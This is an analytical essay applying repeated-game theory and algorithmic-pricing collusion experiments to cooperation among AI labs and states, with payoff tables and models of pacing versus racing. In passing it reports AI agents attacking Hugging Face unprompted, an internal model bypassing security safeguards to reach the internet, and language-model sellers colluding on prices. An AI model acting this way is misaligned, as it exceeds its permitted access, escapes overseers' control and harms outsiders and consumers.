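| Sellers | Q-learners' profit gain | DeepSeek price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | DeepSeek profit gain |
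|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 85 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 91 |
| **3** | 64 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100 |
| **4** | 56 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 57 |
| **5** | – | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | – |

When three language models competed, they charged the monopoly price. Four took 542 periods on average to settle, compared with 195 for two. Five never settled within 1,000 periods, and the lowest price in the final period averaged 1.51. Keppo and colleagues put this 3 per cent above the competitive level, but they compared every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, and 1.51 is 15 per cent above the competitive price for five.

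Q-learners collude less when there are more sellers, partly because learning is harder. An agent's table has 3,375 entries with two sellers and more than 750,000 with four, so the same amount of exploration covers much less of it. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore more, their profit gain rose from 64 to about 75 per cent. In early laboratory experiments with people, collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four, although some later experiments found more collusion.

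### Different language models in one market

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested whether collusion depends on the sellers using the same model. Four sellers competed in Calvano's market, run by inexpensive models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek with reasoning at the lowest setting. The prompt said that the game would last an unknown number of rounds. In markets that mixed two models, each model ran two sellers. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 periods, and the figures below come from the last 50 periods.

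| Models | Profit gain (%) | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | 79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| **Gemini** | 72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| **DeepSeek** | 24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| **GPT** | −15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| **Gemini and Claude** | 92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| **Gemini and DeepSeek** | 73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| **Claude and DeepSeek** | 33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| **Gemini and GPT** | 35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| **Claude and GPT** | −4 | 1.55 | 3 |
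| **GPT and DeepSeek** | −11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| **All four** | 2 | 1.41 | 5 |

Which models the sellers used mattered more than whether they all used the same one. The average profit gain was 31 per cent in mixed markets and 40 per cent in single-model markets, but the difference was not significant. The market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, though after correction for multiple comparisons the difference remained significant on only one of Lee's two tests. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors, who paired models from different developers in two-seller markets, also found roughly as much collusion as among identical models.

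GPT's low profits came from erratic pricing rather than competition. Its prices drifted without settling, and in 14 of 20 runs they were well above the monopoly level. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling, whichever model ran the other two.

Lee's data also raise doubts about the mechanism. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices fell for about 30 periods and then mostly stopped changing. From then on, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut with a price cut only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers only 18 per cent. This weak punishment reduced Gemini's profit in its market with DeepSeek, where Gemini charged 1.85 and had a profit gain of 59 per cent, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and had a gain of 87 per cent. A seller that keeps its price high without retaliating can hold up the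 market price, but its rivals get most of the benefit.

Keppo and colleagues also found that a difference in capability did little to weaken collusion. When a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters replaced one of the two larger ones, the price fell only from 1.80 to 1.78, though the sellers took more than twice as long to settle. Sellers can apparently differ in skill, and sometimes in model, and still keep prices high. Differences in patience or in what they can observe weaken collusion more, as repeated-game theory predicts.

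### Partners who have not trained together

Q-learners depend much more on the rival they trained with, which is why the profit gain of Calvano's trained agents collapsed when they met new rivals. The agents no longer explored but kept updating their estimates, and the new pairs settled again in less than a tenth of the original training time. Their profit gain was then somewhat lower than before, but it could return to the original level if exploration resumed.

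A firm would presumably train its pricing software in simulation before using it. Calvano and colleagues point out that this works well for games such as chess, where a good move is good against almost any opponent. In a pricing game, two sellers must also arrive at the same price and the same response to cheating, and they could have learned many different combinations of the two.

Keppo and colleagues matched a trained Q-learner with a patient DeepSeek seller. Prices never settled within 1,000 periods. At the end, the lower of the two prices averaged 2 per cent above the competitive level if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8 per cent if it was still adapting. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between kinds of algorithm, since a Q-learner cannot interpret a language model's attempts to signal cooperation. But each Q-learner had trained with a different partner, and Q-learners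 also do badly with unfamiliar Q-learners. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, though a control in which the Q-learner met another from a separate training run would have helped.

This problem affects language models less, because every run starts with sellers that have had no previous contact. The DeepSeek sellers still reached a high price in about 200 periods, and so did many of Lee's mixed markets.

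### A price cut that could end the contest

Collusion based on threats requires patience on both sides, some way to notice cheating, and a rival whose responses the seller has learned or can predict. Constant demand, equal costs and a small number of sellers make it stronger, but it can survive without them. The experiments provide less evidence about high stakes, because none of them allows a seller to win for good. Every boom in Ye's market ends, and the rival is always there in the next period to retaliate. In Calvano's test with entry and exit, firms left the market at random, never because a rival had undercut them.

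The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this could matter. Suppose the first defection has a chance w of eliminating the other player, after which the defector earns 5 in every later round. If it fails, both players defect from then on. The defector gains 2 points now. In later rounds she gains 2 with probability w and loses 2 otherwise, so her average loss is 2 × (1 − 2w) per round. Grim trigger can then support cooperation only if

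δ ≥ 1/(2 − 2w).

The threshold rises from 0.5 when w is 0 to 0.67 when w is 0.25 and 0.83 when w is 0.4, and no amount of patience is enough once w reaches 0.5.

Ye's booms also differ from such a contest because they arrive at random, so today's demand doesn't help predict tomorrow's. Haltiwanger and Harrington, whom Ye cites, studied demand that rises and falls in a cycle. They found that, at the same level of demand, sellers charge less when demand is falling than when it is rising, because a shrinking market leaves less future profit to lose. A seller who expects the biggest prize to come last has even less to lose by cheating when it arrives, but the sellers in these four studies never faced that situation.

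## Which of the conditions hold in AI development races

People who talk about an AI race usually mean a contest between frontier AI companies (labs) such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or one between states, chiefly the United States and China. The sellers in the pricing studies compete as rough equals in an unchanging market, with low stakes and no known end. They see each other's prices immediately, can retaliate quickly and cheaply, and practise for hundreds of thousands of periods. Some of these conditions hold for the labs but not for the states.

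### A setting that keeps changing

In an AI race the payoffs keep growing, unlike those in Calvano's main experiment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, the largest on record.

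Growth in payoffs doesn't by itself undermine cooperation. Suppose every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma grows by a factor of g each round. Each round then counts δ × g times as much as the one before, and grim trigger supports cooperation when δ × g is at least one half. If payoffs grow by half each round, a δ of one third is enough. Growth becomes a problem when players expect payoffs to grow until the game ends, because the gain from defecting is then largest when the fewest rounds remain.

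Rapid change also makes a rival's behaviour harder to interpret. A lab that pulls ahead may have broken an understanding about pace, or it may have sped up without deciding to race, because its models became more useful to its researchers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has made progress drastically faster across the industry since about the summer.

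### How much a lead is worth

An AI race may have much higher stakes than a pricing market if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let it dominate everyone else. President Donald Trump has summed up this idea as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who expect such an advantage. They argue that AGI could automate most labour, and that many AGI systems working together could speed up economic growth and technological progress, which would also give the state that controlled them military superiority.

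Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to develop AGI would gain this much power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects several reasons for doubt. The political scientist James Fearon argues that a rival could protect its nuclear deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly, and sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production.

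Whether cooperation can hold in an AI race depends mainly on how likely a defector is to eliminate its rival for good, since grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma once that chance reaches one half. Players act on what they believe that chance to be, so even if Fearon is right, a government that disagreed with him would still have a reason to race.

Rendall and colleagues also stress that losing control of AI altogether would endanger the winner too. As an example, Amodei describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 without instructions to do so. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This shared danger makes racing less attractive, but only to players who take it seriously.

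For the labs, a single delay seems to matter less. According to Tech Trenches' critical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. Five months after the delay ended, Anthropic completed its record share sale. It nevertheless warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

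### Labs are closer to equals than states

Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The American labs are therefore more like Calvano's matched sellers than the United States and China are.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gathers estimates of how far China is behind the US in AI. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American labs often keep their best models internal for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the gap. The think tank IFP estimates that the leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese labs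 recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

If each doubling of compute adds the same number of months to a lead, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings that each add a little over three months. American labs could then give up half their compute and lose only about three months of their lead.

ChinaTalk compares the Chinese labs to a cyclist riding close behind the leader. Besides using distillation, they can copy proven techniques and buy training data for less some months after the American labs do. If the leader slows down, the follower has less to copy and may slow down too. A leader that slows alone might therefore lose much less than a player who cooperates with a defector in the prisoner's dilemma. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own labs.

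If so, the leader could show restraint without any cooperation, and its restraint would be little evidence of whether cooperation survives near an end. But ChinaTalk's estimate may not stay accurate. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. If the safeguards work, the Chinese labs will fall further behind but will also depend less on the American pace.

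Inequality also weakens the follower's threats, since a country seven months or more behind cannot punish the leader by quickly overtaking it. Calvano's unequal sellers still cooperated because their prices left the weaker seller better off than competition would have. China would have little reason to keep an agreement that merely preserved the American lead. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so it may not need much persuading at present.

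### An end that people expect but cannot date

Nobody can say when an AI race would end, because forecasts of the most important milestones are decades apart. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei estimates that "a country of geniuses in a data center" is a few years away. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

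A target date is not a last round, because a lab that automates its research will go on competing, probably faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product, and that only a decisive strategic advantage seems to provide one. They also expect the risks to continue long after the first AGI. If nobody can gain such an advantage, rivals will still face each other after every milestone, and a lab that defects can expect the others to respond.

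A shared expectation that another round is becoming less likely is a more realistic threat to cooperation than a known end date. In the first section's example, that expectation alone made both players defect from the start, even though no round was certain to be the last. Public statements in 2026 may have made such an expectation more widely shared. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter warning that AI progress could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control it. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, hoped it would "establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

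Common knowledge helps players coordinate, but unraveling depends on common knowledge that time is running out. The letter helped spread both kinds. Disagreement about dates offers some protection against unraveling, because a lab that expects AGI in 2028 can't be sure that its rivals do too.

### Hidden models

Calvano's sellers see each other's prices after every period. The labs see each other's released models, but not each other's internal models or planned training runs. Mythos, for example, existed for at least four months before its release. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run it postponed in November, or would see the new one.

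A delay in detection changes the condition for cooperation. Suppose a defection stays hidden for k rounds. The defector earns 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round after that, so grim trigger supports cooperation when

3 ≥ 5 × (1 − δ^k) + δ^k, that is, when δ^k ≥ 1/2.

If δ is the chance of another round and a rival takes k rounds to discover a defection, δ^k is the chance that the race is still going when the rival finds out. Cooperation therefore requires this chance to be at least one half. If each round is a month and a defection stays hidden for four months, δ must be at least 0.84, so the race must last a little over six months on average. If the defection stays hidden for seven months, the race must last about ten and a half months on average. Hidden models are therefore a serious problem when the race has only months left, but a small one when it has years left.

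OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep comparable standards. It proposes to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, as a common yardstick. But labs calculate perplexity in different ways, as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes in UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, so the figures are hard to compare.

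Amodei's remedy is to place outside evaluators inside each lab with the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work alongside bank staff. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI followed. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have let evaluators in but not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. METR's review of Anthropic shows that outsiders can already learn something about a lab's pace.

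States have a harder time monitoring each other's progress. Governments can count planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is difficult to count and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Two governments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. Amodei considers verification an unsolved problem for any agreement with authoritarian governments.

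### Slow and costly retaliation

Labs cannot retaliate as quickly as Calvano's sellers. A lab that wants to punish a rival for racing has to speed up its own work. Pretraining, the first stage of building a large model, takes the longest, so the punishment may begin months after the offence.

A lab that speeds up to punish one competitor also puts pressure on all the others, including those that kept to pacing, and adds to a risk that everybody shares. A price war at least benefits buyers. A lab that threatened to race would have to convince its rivals that it would knowingly increase a danger to itself.

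States have more drastic options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if governments believe AGI would be decisive, they have an incentive to go to war to stop a rival from getting it. War would be a severe punishment, but it would hurt the state that started it so badly that the threat may not be credible. Restrictions on chip exports do less harm to the state that imposes them. Amodei wants the United States to keep them while it seeks cooperation with China on safety. But restrictions deter racing only if they end when the racing does, so keeping them in place whatever China does would give it no incentive to stop.

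Rewards for restraint may work better than punishments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. The reward reaches the responsible company directly, without any threat from its rivals. However, Amodei gives only his own account as evidence for this effect, and he has an obvious interest in it. thezvi adds that candidates who want to please Anthropic may cite a practice that hardly mattered to them.

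### A race that happens once

A leading lab makes only a few major moves a year, far fewer than Calvano's agents needed to settle on a price. Between September and November 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models. The labs have interacted often enough to learn each other's habits, but no lab or state has reached the end of an AI race.

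Because the labs lack practice, they cannot settle into mutual restraint by trial and error the way the sellers did. They also cannot learn from experience that late defection benefits them, the way the DQN agents did, and would have to work that out by reasoning.

Incidents give labs some practice of a different kind. Amodei urges every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Doing so would teach the labs about the dangers of racing, but not about how rivals behave near the end of the race.

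### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened an earlier promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, not on what the rival did last, so it is not conditional cooperation in the way tit-for-tat is. The labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a significant lead may be rare.

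The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that each company and each country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. In effect, they described a prisoner's dilemma and asked an outside party to change its rules. Instead of asking their employers to slow down, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing progress.

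Amodei made his own three-step proposal on 12 September. The first step was embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to on its own. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. A few days later, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed the obstacles, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from Trump. By then OpenAI had put off going public that year while it continued its safety work.

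OpenAI paused some of its training twice. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* links the second pause to an internal model that had bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation. OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

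On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also welcomed White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can reduce misunderstandings between the two countries, but it doesn't limit how fast either develops AI. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) observed that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

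Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it put off the start of pretraining for its next models from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists its other measures. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improved, and it was moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei asked Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on every frontier lab.

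OpenAI responded within hours by proposing a flexible limit on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. Labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited a large improvement in its Gemini model's performance to self-improvement, the kind of progress Amodei wants to slow down.

### Cooperation, self-interest or a response to incidents

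Cooperation in a repeated game is itself a form of self-interest, so a self-interested act can still be cooperative. But if the act would benefit a developer even when its rivals were racing, it is not evidence that cooperation can survive in a race.

OpenAI's pauses look mainly like responses to incidents. A company whose models attack outsiders or get past its own security has reasons to pause regardless of what its competitors do, including to prevent further damage. OpenAI may still have lost ground to competitors by pausing, but the pauses aren't evidence that it was responding to restraint by others.

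Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain this way, because Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused it. But the delay had private benefits. Anthropic had already disclosed it in its prospectus in October, and said the reason was to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from theft. A lab would want this protection even if every rival were racing. Smaller-scale research also continued during the delay and would make up some of the lost time, though Amodei says by no means all of it.

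Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day the delay was announced. This is weak evidence that the delay cost the company little, because a widely followed share index added Anthropic that day and index funds had to buy its shares.

Critics see other private motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accuses Amodei of seeking rules that large labs can afford and start-ups cannot. The Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argues that a slowdown would help the labs financially, since each new model costs more to build than the last. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation of regulatory capture because industries usually capture regulators slowly and in private, not in a public debate.

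The size of the sacrifice also matters. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14-day waiting period as far too short. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case the waiting periods would total only 84 days. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a small first step.

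The clearest case of reciprocity is the commitment to embedded evaluators, which Anthropic made without waiting for its rivals and OpenAI then matched. This resembles a tit-for-tat player cooperating first and the other player cooperating in return, but the commitment is to being observed rather than to slowing down. There is no comparable evidence of one lab slowing because another did. METR found that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as a year earlier, so its restraint had not stopped the acceleration, though it might have moved faster still without that restraint.

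The labs don't seem to expect restraint to last without enforcement. Amodei wrote that the only way to ensure universal compliance was to "mandate it in law". Like the penalty and the inspector in the advisor's agreement, a law would make defection unprofitable even in a last round. The labs may also need a law that permits them to slow down together, because the authorities could treat an agreement among competitors as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Calvano's sellers kept prices high without an agreement, but the labs cannot yet observe each other well enough to slow down that way.

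### The conditions compared

| Condition in the pricing studies | Labs | States | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unchanging setting** | Fails | Fails | WPXI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago. |
| **Low stakes** | Holds in part, for now | Fails if governments expect a decisive lead | Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and recovered. Rendall and colleagues cite reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive. |
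| **Equal players** | Mostly holds | Fails | American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. ChinaTalk puts China about seven months behind, with about a sixteenth of the compute. |
| **No known end** | Holds, but less securely as expectations converge | Holds, but less securely as expectations converge | Forecasts range from a few years to decades. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find no clear goal other than a decisive advantage. |
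| **Moves seen at once** | Fails, though evaluators help | Fails | Labs keep models internal for months, and OpenAI does not know its rivals' standards. Governments cannot easily count AI capabilities. |
| **Fast, cheap retaliation** | Fails | Fails | Pretraining is slow and expensive, racing adds to shared risk, and a preventive war would be ruinous. |
| **Long practice** | Fails | Fails | Labs make a few major moves a year, and nobody has reached the end of an AI race before. |

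## Models and experiments of AI races

A pricing market only partly resembles an AI race, so some researchers have modelled the race directly, and others have had people and language models play a simplified version. The modellers disagree about the payoffs. This matters because cooperation can unravel from a known end only if the players would defect in the last round, and in some versions of the race they would not.

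### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Root models the rivalry between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding pre-emptive strikes or the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce makes the rivalry worse, and so does repeating the game. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse of AI or AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

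Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. A simple model shows when a prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust dilemma. Suppose that building a very powerful AI causes a disaster with probability p, in which case both sides lose D. Otherwise the side that builds it gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each is equally likely to win, and if neither does, both get 0.

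A side that builds alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD. It would rather hold back together with its rival when this is below 0, which means that

p > W/(W + D).

With W = 10 and D = 40, the threshold is 20 per cent. The table shows one side's expected payoff below and above it.

| | p = 10% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| **Build while the other holds back** | 5 | −5 |
| **Neither builds** | 0 | 0 |
| **Both build** | −4 | −12 |
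| **Hold back while the other builds** | −13 | −19 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a trust dilemma. If a disaster is only as bad as winning is good, p must exceed 50 per cent for the game to be a trust dilemma. If a disaster is nine times as bad, p need only exceed 10 per cent. How much the loser loses doesn't affect the threshold, because it makes no difference to a side whose rival is holding back.

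In a trust dilemma, holding back together is an equilibrium even in a single round. Two players can therefore cooperate in a known last round, so backward induction does not rule out cooperation in earlier rounds. But building together is also an equilibrium, so each side needs some confidence that the other will hold back. At p = 30 per cent, holding back scores 5 points more than building if the rival also holds back, and 7 points less if the rival builds. A side should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 58 per cent likely (7/12) to do the same.

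This result depends on what each side believes about p. If one side puts the risk at 10 per cent, it will build regardless of what its rival does, and a rival that knows this will build too, even one that puts the risk at 30 per cent. A leader who expects AI to cure ageing may value winning far more than his country does. But the model assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser's AI could cause one too, a second project would add to the danger, and holding back might be better even if the rival builds.

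Developers' public statements somewhat support the trust-dilemma reading. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Taken literally, Hassabis's answer means he would rather pause with his rivals than race ahead of them, which is not true of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. However, a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to give that answer.

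### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh derive the payoffs from the race itself. Each of two firms can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, and its capability is the sum of its past development. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is above the threshold, and its rate per year is called the hazard. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g, and racing means developing at speed 1.

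A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate, β. Future profits are discounted at rate r. The examples below use α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.2 a year. With these numbers, a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profit by 35 per cent, and a year of its rival's development lowers it by 18 per cent.

Suppose the hazard is the same, λ, however far the leader is above the threshold. If both firms start on the threshold and pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year without risk. Their discounted profits come to

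1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/0.15 = 6.67

times the initial yearly profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but each firm must also allow for the chance that a disaster has ended them. The hazard therefore has the same effect as extra discounting, and the total is

1/(r + λ − (α − β)) = 1/(0.1 + λ).

Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), a threshold of 0.05 in this example. At a hazard of 0.1, joint pacing is worth 6.67 and joint racing is worth 5.

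This comparison doesn't show that pacing is an equilibrium, because each firm chooses only its own speed. If one firm races while the other keeps pacing, the racer's profit grows at α − gβ, or 0.2 a year. At a hazard of 0.1, that profit is worth 10, compared with 6.67 if both firms pace. The firm that keeps pacing gets 2.86, because its share shrinks and it faces the same danger as the racer. The table gives these values for three hazards, assuming that each firm picks one speed and keeps to it.

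| | λ = 0.025 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race while the other paces** | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| **Both pace** | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| **Both race** | 8 | 5 | 3.33 |
| **Pace while the other races** | 3.64 | 2.86 | 2.22 |

At the lowest hazard, both firms are better off racing, so they face no dilemma. At a hazard of 0.1 the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and at 0.2 they form a trust dilemma. In this model, the dispute about the type of game is therefore a dispute about how dangerous the firms believe the technology to be.

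### Racing, pacing, or either

The firms in the model can change speed at any time, so each can respond to what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh first consider strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. With these strategies, the boundaries between low, intermediate and high risk are hazards of (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 0.05 and 0.15 in the example.

When the hazard is below 0.05, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. A firm that races from a tie always has the leading capability, so it faces the same risk as if both firms raced, and its profits are at least as high whatever its rival does. At a hazard of 0.025, it can therefore guarantee itself 8 by racing, more than the 6.67 it would get from pacing.

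Between 0.05 and 0.15, both racing and pacing are equilibria. In the pacing equilibrium, firms pace when they are level on the threshold. If one falls behind, it develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader chooses the best moment to wait for it. Both firms prefer this outcome to a race, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone, because a rival that always races would overtake it.

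Above 0.15, pacing is still an equilibrium, but always racing is not. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead, exactly on the threshold, and its rival always races. The leader can pace safely until the rival has nearly caught up, and it gains more by avoiding danger than it loses by letting its lead shrink.

Firms may have to start pacing early. Suppose two tied firms are already above the threshold at a hazard of 0.1. To return to it, they must stop and wait for safety to catch up, and a disaster can still happen while they wait. In the example, waiting is worth more than racing forever only if it takes less than about 2.3 years. Firms that would have to wait longer will race even under the pacing strategy.

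Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that depend on the whole history. They show that, for hazards up to the upper boundary, grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms value joint pacing at least as much as joint racing at every capability level they would pass through. In the example, this comparison has the same result at every level. With other profits the result might vary between levels, which is the closest the model comes to unraveling. If the firms could foresee a level at which one of them would prefer joint racing, permanent pacing would not be an equilibrium, even if that level were years away.

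An equilibrium can be profitable for the firms and still be unsafe. When r + λ is less than α and the hazard is in the middle region, there are equilibria in which the firms take delayed, reciprocal turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. These firms lose only their profits in a disaster. If they also took into account the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

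### Capabilities that the rival cannot see

These results assume that each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays inside the firm for a fixed time L, and that it earns profits, adds to the danger and becomes visible to the rival only after that time. A firm that races in secret gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, and keeps this lead even if the rival then races too.

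In the example, racing in secret is worth

(1 − e^(−λL))/λ + e^(−λL)/(0.1 + λ),

counted from the release of the first model built at the faster speed. The first term is the profit earned while the rival still paces, and the second is the profit earned after it has begun to race. Pacing survives as long as the sum is no more than 6.67. The table gives the longest lag at which it does.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
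|---|---|
| **0.055** | 4 months |
| **0.06** | 8 months |
| **0.08** | 2.2 years |
| **0.10** | 4.1 years |
| **0.15 or more** | Any |

The parameters are invented, so only the pattern matters. Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is just large enough to make pacing worthwhile, because setting off a race then loses little. When the danger is 0.15 or higher, secrecy does no damage, because racing would bring no gain even against a rival that never reacted. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

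Fudenberg and Koh conclude that outside evaluators who report on internal models would make pacing easier to sustain, which supports the commitments that Anthropic and OpenAI have made. But their model probably understates the problem, because it assumes that hidden AI models are harmless until release, and the one that led OpenAI to pause training in September was harmful before release.

### When backward induction leads firms to stop

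In *Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of the two papers, backward induction plays the opposite role from the one it plays in the unraveling argument. Each firm develops at full speed until it stops, and stopping is permanent. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning profits from their existing technology.

Suppose the hazard starts at 0.05 a year and grows as e^(0.4t), with the same α and β as before. A firm whose rival has stopped gains by continuing only while the hazard is below α = 0.3. The hazard reaches that level after about 4.5 years. If both firms are still developing then, each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone. Each therefore does better to stop at once. Fudenberg and Koh prove that under these conditions no equilibrium carries the frontier past this point.

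But the firms stop too late. Together they would do best to stop when the hazard reaches α − β = 0.1, after about 1.7 years. The chance that a disaster has happened is 12 per cent by then and 47 per cent after 4.5 years.

As in the unraveling argument, rationality must be common knowledge, but here this common knowledge helps the players cooperate. Unlike a player in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, a rational firm stops if the other does once the hazard is high enough. Because stopping is visible and final, either firm can stop first and rely on the other to follow.

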